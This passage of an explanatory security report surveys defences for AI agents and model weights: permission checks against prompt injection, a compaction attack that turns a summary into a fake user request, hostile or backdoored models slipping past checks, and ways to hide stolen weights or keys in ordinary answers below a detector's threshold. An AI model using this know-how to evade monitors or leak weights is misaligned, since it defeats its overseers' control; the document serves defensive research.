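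At each call, PACE makes two checks. The path check maps which data could have influenced the call, and proposes a way to break any path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action, usually by blocking the call. The authority check lists the call's effects and compares them with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Nothing the model writes can add to those permissions. Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately and together on a subset of AgentDojo, using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters:

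| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The path check prevented most useful work when used alone, because most tasks involve acting on something the agent has read. The complete system recovers many of these tasks by allowing a blocked call if the authority check accepts it. The proof that untrusted data cannot reach an unsafe action covers only a stricter version without this exception, so the tested version still checks authority but lacks that guarantee.

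Across eight full benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It still let through 30.8% of InjecAgent's reinforced attacks with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Li and colleagues also tested older defences with newer models and on other benchmarks, and the results were much worse than those in the original papers. In the most successful category of AgentDojo attacks, 28% succeeded against CaMeL with a DeepSeek model and 36% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of those attacks may fall outside CaMeL's threat model. On PASB, another benchmark, between 62.5% and 80% of attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 85% to 97.5% against undefended agents. A defence's score on AgentDojo is therefore a poor guide to its score on other benchmarks, even when the attacks are ordinary prompt injections.

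### Attackers who know the defence

Benchmarks with fixed attacks have been misleading before. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve earlier defences that worked inside the model or filtered its text. Most had reported almost no successful attacks, but adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In June 2026, Narisetty's team tested whether Progent would fail in the same way. They attacked the language model that updates Progent's policy, because it is the only part of the system that hostile text can manipulate.

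| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, and the figures varied little over three runs. But the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used a small model with 7 billion parameters and eight user tasks from each of three workplaces. In the office workplace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks can't show whether Progent helps. The researchers are open about these limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

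Li and colleagues ran a stronger search against PACE. They chose 30 attacker goals that the user's request did not authorise and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. The search succeeded on 21 of the goals when the agent had no defence and on none when it had PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

In both experiments, researchers looked for ways to make the system permit a forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues left open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions the policy allows.

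### When a summary replaces the user's words

Long conversations create a problem that does not appear in short benchmarks. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every time, the product inserted the summary as a message from the user. A system like Progent, which derives permissions from the user's latest message, may then treat the summary as a request from the user.

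In an experiment published in November, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number but contains no instructions. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Policies derived from the summary permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies derived from the user's own messages never did. Agents acting under policies derived from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

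Progent enforced its policies correctly throughout, but the request had come from the wrong source. Fei and colleagues had to change Progent to expose the problem, because its integrations write the policy only once per session. Keeping that first policy avoids using the summary, but the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks that way, compared with 41 when each request got a new policy.

Better summaries would not fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the chance that the system permits a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*_A the chance for a forged one. If the system sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote each part, then:

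*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance between genuine and forged text, ranges from 0 when they are indistinguishable to 1 when a reader can always tell them apart. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forgeries. The summarising models' behaviour agrees with this. The newest ones nearly always flagged injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged a plain account number, which looks just like a real one.

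The remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The harness attaches a keyed hash to each user message as it arrives and keeps the messages in order. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, while the policy writer reads only the complete list of authenticated messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked runs where the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. Eight adaptive attacks on the mechanism also failed. An attacker who can tamper with stored messages can still stop the agent from working.

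Authenticating the user's messages does not help if the user says "pay the account in the notice", since the system must still check whether the notice is genuine. CaMeL bases authorization on labelled values instead of the latest message, and it completed the attacker's action in only 3 of 36 runs after compaction. OpenAI has changed Codex's reviewer so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. The older version approved 5 of 33 malicious calls after the researchers altered the stored summary, and the newer version approved none.

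### How far the results apply to a hostile model

Nearly all these tests place the attack in the data, so they cover agents that have been misled rather than malicious ones. The permission checks, however, depend on the proposed call and not on the reason for it. Sharma and Grossman, whose threat model includes malicious agents and models with backdoors, point out that AC4A cannot distinguish an accident from an attack and treats both the same way. If the policy gives the testing agent no route to M7's weights, and the agent cannot bypass the check, a backdoor in the agent's model does not create one.

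The measured success rates carry over much less well to a hostile model. They combine how often a model follows a planted instruction with how often the check blocks the resulting action. A hostile model needs no planted instruction, and it can avoid calls that it predicts the check will refuse. The owner therefore needs to know the worst outcome the policy permits, which benchmark averages do not show.

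Some defences also depend on the model being trustworthy. Costa and colleagues list the model among the trusted parts of FIDES. The FIDES labels record whether the model has read anything untrusted, but a model with a backdoor can cause harm after reading only trusted data. CaMeL trusts the program that the planning model writes, so a hostile planner could put an attacker's address directly into it. In Progent, the solver checks changes to the initial policy but not whether that policy was too broad. If the same hostile model wrote the policy and did the work, it could grant itself any permission at the start.

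AgentCap's protection against an invented recipient depends on which of two rules its policy engine applies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write in one place that the engine rejects a protected argument if its support comes "solely from untrusted content", and in another that it rejects an argument that trusted context does not support. Both rules reject an account number planted in a document. But a backdoored model could produce an account number that it learned in training and that appears nowhere in the conversation, and only the second rule clearly stops that payment.

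Broad policies are dangerous with either kind of requester. In Fei and colleagues' banking tests, 78 of 410 policies permitted the attacker's transfer even though the summary had dropped the attacker's account number, mostly because the policies did not restrict the recipient. Under permissive policies like these, including some from the office tasks, agents completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs. A hostile agent could deliberately look for such gaps.

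Permission systems can also fail when data has the wrong label. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Systems that trust everything the user types can fail if the user pastes in text from a hostile website.

Harm can also come from a series of calls that are each acceptable. AC4A's permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent that received permission to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same day. AgentCap's banking token allows one payment, but the rule does not limit how many tokens the agent can request one after another. AgentCap policies can forbid risky combinations, such as reading customer records and sending outside email. But AgentCap checks for these combinations within one session and does not yet track where data came from across sessions, so an agent could save the records to a file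 in one session and email them in another.

### Lost tasks and the work of writing policies

The checks themselves take almost no time. Every step that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Defences that rely on extra model calls add much more overhead. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The larger drawback is often that agents complete fewer legitimate tasks. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo and no attack present, agents completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's rate was lower because its generated rules often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not foreseen. PACE reduced completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but from 66.7% to 33.3% on a subset of AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Asking the user to approve more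 actions can recover some of these tasks, but attackers can then try to deceive the user, and people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Hand-written policies need no extra model calls but are easy to get wrong. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed their own customer-service policy, which had only eight permissions, they found that nobody could delete a customer because two rules contradicted each other. Their banking policy had a similar fault. Software can find such contradictions and list pairs of permissions that together would allow data to leak. Eight permissions make 28 pairs, but 100 would make 4,950, and somebody still has to decide which are dangerous.

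These drawbacks are easiest to justify for narrow, repeated work such as the model test. Its designers know which tools the agent needs and which arguments are normal, so they can write a strict policy once that blocks few legitimate calls. A general assistant needs either much broader permissions or frequent approval from its user, and both weaken the protection that the benchmarks measured.

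## Keeping model weights from programs that must use them

A permission system can deny the testing agent all access to M7's weights, but the serving program must read them and training programs must write them. Lampson's confinement problem so applies to both kinds of program, although leaking 1 TB of weights through ordinary answers would be slow.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve special protection. Reproducing a leading model takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can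 also avoid the owner's restrictions and monitoring.

Weights are also easier to protect than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can remember the architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. But few people need to copy the weights, because most can work through an interface that runs the model and returns results.

### Five levels and 38 ways in

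RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each of its security levels (SL) is the protection needed against one class.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
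| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights:

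| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an authentication product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training a new model on the answers |
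| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Better authentication does little against most of these attacks. An attacker who finds an unprotected backup does not need to defeat the reference monitor, and a bribed employee may already have permission to read the weights.

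The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so only SL4 and SL5 need to address them.

These scores are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. RAND thought the scores might be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and the public learns of only some attacks. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

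### A draft standard for SL5

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of a standard for the highest level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls.

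The draft describes a network with no outside connection. Programs can read the protected weights only inside "weight enclaves" on that network. If M7 were in such an enclave, its serving program would run there, and the testing agent would send questions from elsewhere on the network.

An enclave blocks every program that the organisation has not tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher cannot open a session there and try out commands. Code that M7 writes for an experiment runs outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges.

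A signature shows that somebody approved a program, but several approved operations may still leak data when an attacker combines them. Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, cannot prevent this. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the organisation could combine many small operations into larger ones and verify each as a whole.

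Sensitive operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need approval from two authorised people. For operations on the weights, at least one must hold the highest of five clearance levels. The organisation can enforce two-person approval by splitting a secret between them. For example, it could give one person a random 256-bit string and the other the exclusive-or of that string and a 256-bit key. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but taking the exclusive-or of the two restores it.

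Requiring two approvers stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate. It can also fail if both approvers rely on the same misleading information. The draft applies a similar rule to the rooms that hold the equipment, where two cleared people must always be present. It lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents.

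**Accelerators that do not trust the host.** A large model runs on many accelerators, and the computers that host them normally manage the connections. Under the draft, each accelerator has an identity key in its hardware and authenticates the others directly before they exchange data. It can also attest to its software, as a TEE does. When data arrives through the host, the accelerator follows these steps:

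1. It receives the data in encrypted form.
2. It removes the host's access to the memory it will use.
3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result.
5. It gives the host access again.

An attacker who controls the host then sees only encrypted data. Current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a TEE in the host's processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to approach chip makers now, because new hardware features take years to develop.

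**A cap on outbound data.** Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft leaves the number to each organisation, but the calculation is simple:

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

An owner should base this calculation on the smallest copy worth stealing. If M7 stores each weight in 16 bits and a thief would accept a less precise version with 4 bits per weight, all these times fall to a quarter.

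The cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs the organisation needs, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. To stay under the cap, an organisation can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or send only summaries of results. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. This requirement could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large updates constantly.

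The draft's main use case is a laboratory that has almost automated its own AI research and values its models mostly for internal work. A public service could not operate this way. If it sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, it needs 93 megabits per second of outbound bandwidth, which is enough to copy M7 out in a day.

### What the draft leaves out

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a form of insider threat, and say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models. But they state that "this revision does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI", and that later revisions will probably address the problem more directly.

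The overlap is real for theft of the weights. If M7 were hostile, it could not run its own code next to its weights, and the cap would slow any attempt to send them out. Sabotage is harder to prevent. One of the draft's suggestions for saving bandwidth is to send high-level research plans out of the enclave for less capable models to carry out. A plan a few pages long would fit under any practical cap, even if following it would damage the research. Two human approvers may not help much if both depend on M7 to explain the plan.

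SL5 remains a goal. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's first author, Nevo, proposes a national programme for hardware, software, staff and buildings. The programme is meant to let the United States protect its AI systems at this level if that became strategically important.

Some laboratories have adopted parts of the approach. Anthropic limits uploads from the systems that hold its weights, according to Rinberg, who studies weight theft. The company announced these limits in May 2025. Rinberg traces the idea to an earlier post by Ryan Greenblatt.

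### Weights on rented machines

Many companies serve their models on rented GPUs, where they control the software but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring machines. For this situation, *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no special hardware.

Serving software usually stores a model's weights in long, continuous stretches of GPU memory and loads the layers in order. Another user of the same machine who gets a raw copy of the memory can use this regularity to rebuild the model. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers and scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pieces. It also fills idle capacity on the connection between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The serving program keeps a map of the pieces, so it works as before.

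For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, CloakLM reduced the share of the weights' address ranges backed by contiguous physical memory from 91% to 2%. Shuffling took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in the model's answers. Their attack rebuilt 11 GB of an unprotected model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with CloakLM it could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time.

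That attack tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model has 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so the search's failure is unsurprising. An attacker with a better way to match pieces might need far fewer attempts. The weights remain unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

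CloakLM does not protect the weights if an attacker takes over the host, because the host has the map. It therefore helps against outsiders and dishonest neighbours, but a hostile serving program can still read everything.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

Upload limits are practical for backups, logs and engineers' connections, which do not need to send much data, but less practical for answers to users, which the service exists to send. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In 2025, Rinberg and four co-authors proposed detecting this by recomputing some of the answers on a separate machine.

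A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so another machine using the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. In practice, more than 98% of tokens match. The rest differ because GPUs round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the choice of token.

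The check has three steps:

1. A trusted logging system records each prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model.
2. An isolated server picks some of these records at random and recomputes the model's probabilities. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it again.
3. For each token, the server estimates whether rounding could explain any difference. It flags tokens that are too unlikely.

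The method for scoring tokens comes from *DiFR*, which was designed to reveal errors and tampering by companies that run models for others.

Rinberg's team analysed the remaining risk as a game. The attacker controls the server and tries to pass a secret string of *n* random bits, which stands for the weights, to an accomplice who receives the answer. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string and the checker does not flag the answer. Suppose that an answer has *ℓ* tokens and that the checker accepts at most 2^(*ℓτ*) different answers, where *τ* is a number of bits per token. Then:

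attacker's chance of winning − 2^(−*n*) ≤ (2^(*ℓτ*) − 1) / 2^*n*

The term 2^(−*n*) is the chance of guessing the string. If an answer has 500 tokens and *τ* is 0.1, it can carry at most 50 bits, and the chance of conveying a 100-bit string is about 1 in 10¹⁵. The bound holds however clever the attacker is, because it depends only on how many answers the checker accepts. Recomputing leaves far fewer acceptable answers than an ordinary filter does, because the checker can compare each answer with the one the model should have given.

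The team measured the limit for four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information that could be hidden in answers to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of legitimately generated tokens.

That rate is per token, so the chance of a false flag is higher for a whole answer. At exactly 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain one. The score for rounding errors performs worse alone. It gives about 0.1% of honest tokens its most suspicious value, and at that rate 39% of such answers would contain a false flag. The team reduced false flags by also considering how highly the model had ranked the token. The mathematical bound on false flags doesn't help in choosing a setting, because it falls below 100% only when the checker is loose enough to accept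 every answer.

### How long the weights and a key would take

Suppose that an attacker controls all the output of a service that sends 1,000 GB a day:

| Stolen data | If all output can carry it | If 0.5% of output can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| M7's weights, 1 TB | 1 day | 200 days |
| A 32-byte key | 3 microseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |

The check gives the owner months to notice the theft of the weights, but does almost nothing to protect the key. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.085 bits, so an attacker who controls a single conversation could send a 256-bit key in about 3,000 tokens. If the key unlocks an encrypted backup of M7 that the attacker has already copied, the size of the weights no longer protects them. The owner should keep such keys in hardware that the serving program cannot read.

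The server does not have to check every answer. If 1% of answers contained detectable hidden data, a random sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99% probability. But this works only under several conditions:

- The checking server is honest and does not leak the weights itself.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.
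- The attacker cannot choose the seeds.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of answers.

Making the model's calculations fully reproducible would remove the rounding differences, so no data could be hidden in the choice of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab has demonstrated reproducible inference, but it took roughly 60% more compute.

The check compares the answer with the output of a second copy of M7, so it can detect a hostile serving program that changes M7's answers. But if M7 itself is hostile and generates answers whose wording reveals a secret from the prompt, the second copy will produce the same wording and the check will pass.

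### Watching continuously without constant false alarms

A patient attacker may change each answer so little that none looks suspicious on its own. The checker then has to combine evidence from many answers, but the longer it runs, the more chances it has to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens, 250 answers of 280 tokens each would contain about seven false flags.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the checker runs. The method looks for mismatches that rounding cannot easily explain, because the model's choice at that point was not close. Counting every mismatch would not work, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

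The method resembles a series of bets against the server's honesty. It starts with 1 unit of evidence and multiplies it after each answer by:

*E* = 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The checker chooses *λ*, the size of the bet, before it sees the answer. If *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5, its largest permitted value, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow.

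The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, and the same mathematics limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated *q*, which brings the total limit to 1%. They run seven versions of the test, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and average the evidence.

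They tested four models on 1,000 streams of 250 answers each. When the attacker did not know the seed, the method detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It flagged no honest streams. But the streams reused a limited set of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams.

The results were much less consistent when the attacker knew the seed and could make the changes look more like rounding errors. The table shows how many attacks the method detected within 250 answers when the attacker hid data at each of three rates.

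| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two models send each token through only some of their components, and their honest answers contained more mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors sometimes change which components process a token, but four models are too few to confirm this.

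They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classes as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed. These results are partly due to how they used the method, because Rinberg's team had let operators decide how to combine flags.

The highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that outputs 1,000 GB a day would need nearly three years to leak M7, assuming four bytes per token. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets are not safe at such rates.

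The 1% limit applies to false alarms, not missed attacks. It holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were when the operator estimated *q*. Users of a public service constantly change what they ask, so its operator would have to re-estimate *q* regularly.

### What ordinary answers give away

An attacker may not need to break into the server, because a model's answers depend on its weights and therefore reveal something about them. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of *v* possible tokens:

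scores = *W* × internal list

*W* is a table of weights with *v* rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and *h* columns. Because *v* is usually much larger than *h*, the possible lists of scores span at most *h* of the *v* dimensions. Anyone with enough of these lists can calculate *h* and recover *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

At the time, OpenAI's interface revealed enough about its models' output scores for Carlini and colleagues to recover the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the hidden dimension, *h*, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The method did not recover the other layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

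Distillation is harder to stop. A developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but learns to behave similarly. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among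 several. None of these statements includes a measurement of how much the companies gained from distillation.

Access control is a poor defence against distillation because the developer of the imitation model has a valid account and asks permitted questions. A service can withhold token scores, check customers' identities and limit how much each account can ask. But if each account can collect a million tokens a day, 1,000 accounts can collect a billion a day. The owner of M7 can limit a testing agent to 500 calls, far too few to train a good imitation, but a company that sells access to its model cannot set a limit that low for its customers.

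## Incidents, internet scans and surveys

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional, so researchers have scanned the internet to try to find out how many tool servers require callers to log in. A scanner sends the opening message of an MCP session to an address, and a server that accepts it will usually list its tools. The scanner can read the list without running any of the tools.

### How many tool servers let anyone in

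The most careful scan is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Fudan University and Central South University. The team collected 28,715 possible addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and identified 7,973 as live tool servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one false positive.

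Security companies and an independent researcher have run other scans. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) uses the company's own scanning network, and Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) combines eleven sources, including code repositories and lists of web certificates.

| Scan | Servers reached | What it found about authentication |
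|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 1,862 | All 119 servers checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | No overall share |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% asked for nothing, 29.00% for a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 640, of which he tested 414 | 91.8% of those tested did not use OAuth |

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that asked for a static token or key, so it is not the share with no login at all. He counted the servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential in only one run, and found 106 of 464 (23%). His method also inflates the 91.8%, because he excluded servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, as a server with properly configured OAuth may do.

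Padilla also reports 687 tools that offered a command line without access control. Censys had earlier reported the same number of services with "system control" functions in its own data. Counts of different things in different samples are unlikely to match exactly, so Padilla's figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Zhou and colleagues' method may also undercount protected servers. It kept only servers that returned a valid MCP message, so it would exclude any that reject unauthenticated requests with a plain error page. Their search also misses servers on private networks and behind firewalls or content delivery networks. No internet scan can detect tool servers that run locally on a user's machine, which may be the majority.

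Many of the servers that scans find are unimportant. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled were tests or demonstrations. In Padilla's scans, 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later. Censys found a server that appeared to expose a company's API keys, but concluded that it was probably a honeypot, a decoy for attracting attackers. It also found 1,056 services that advertised database queries, but it ran none of their tools, so it could not tell how many were connected to real data.

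The exceptions can still do serious harm. One open server in the academic study, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. An open server can also expose systems that do require a login. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that some servers require no credentials from the caller but use their own to connect to a database or other service. The database then receives a valid login from a known program, just as the operating system in Hardy's example received an authorized request from the compiler.

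Unknown parties are searching the internet for MCP servers. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded correctly formed MCP opening messages from 49 IP addresses, although some of the senders may have been researchers.

*InferD* (2026) cites a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, which found that many lacked authentication and encryption. The paper attributes this to software whose designers assumed the network could be trusted. Ollama, a popular program for running models, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network. Operators are then supposed to add a firewall, but some do not.

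### Weak OAuth and long-lived keys

Servers that use OAuth can still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a program with any return address, so an attacker who tricked a user into approving that program would receive the one-time code. On 81 servers, the authorisation server let a program omit or weaken the hashed secret that stops a thief from redeeming an intercepted code. On 72, the consent page did not show where the code would go.

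These 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 that used OAuth. The team started with the 1,118 that allowed programs to register themselves, because they could not automate tests of the others. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls. The selection therefore tended to exclude the servers most likely to be well protected.

Static keys are common on the other side of tool servers as well, where the server logs in to the services it uses. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, surveyed 5,205 code repositories for Astrix, a security company. A language model read each repository's README file, the introductory page that explains how to install the software:

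| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Server mentions credentials of some kind | 88% |
| Static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
| Credentials of a kind the model could not identify | 26.4% |

About 30% of the repositories did not contain real tool servers. The survey also favoured popular projects, and a README describes what the developer recommends, which may differ from what a company runs. Because the "unknown" group is large, OAuth's true share could be several times higher. Astrix sells software for managing such credentials and released a free tool with the survey, so it had an interest in calling the result confirmation of "a major security risk". The survey counted documented methods and did not look for stolen keys.

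Better evidence that long-lived keys are dangerous comes from outside AI. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 working keys that anyone could read, or about one for every 5,700 sites. The keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless for almost all of that time. After the researchers notified those responsible, about half of the keys disappeared within two weeks.

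### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Each connection used OAuth tokens, which Drift stored in its cloud environment. According to The Record, an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were stored there.

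Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from many companies from 8 August until at least 18 August. The tokens were genuine, and Salesforce accepted them. The thief then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The thief also used tokens for another Drift integration to open a very small number of Google email accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

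Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its own case. The thief logged in on 12 August, spent several days exploring, and on 17 August exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August. Customers had pasted 104 Cloudflare API tokens into their support messages. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

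This was a credential theft in the ordinary sense, and the language model in the chat agent played no part in it. Several mechanisms could have reduced the damage:

- **Narrower permissions.** A website chat tool may need to open a support case, but it is hard to see why it would need to export every case. This limit would have worked however the thief got the token.
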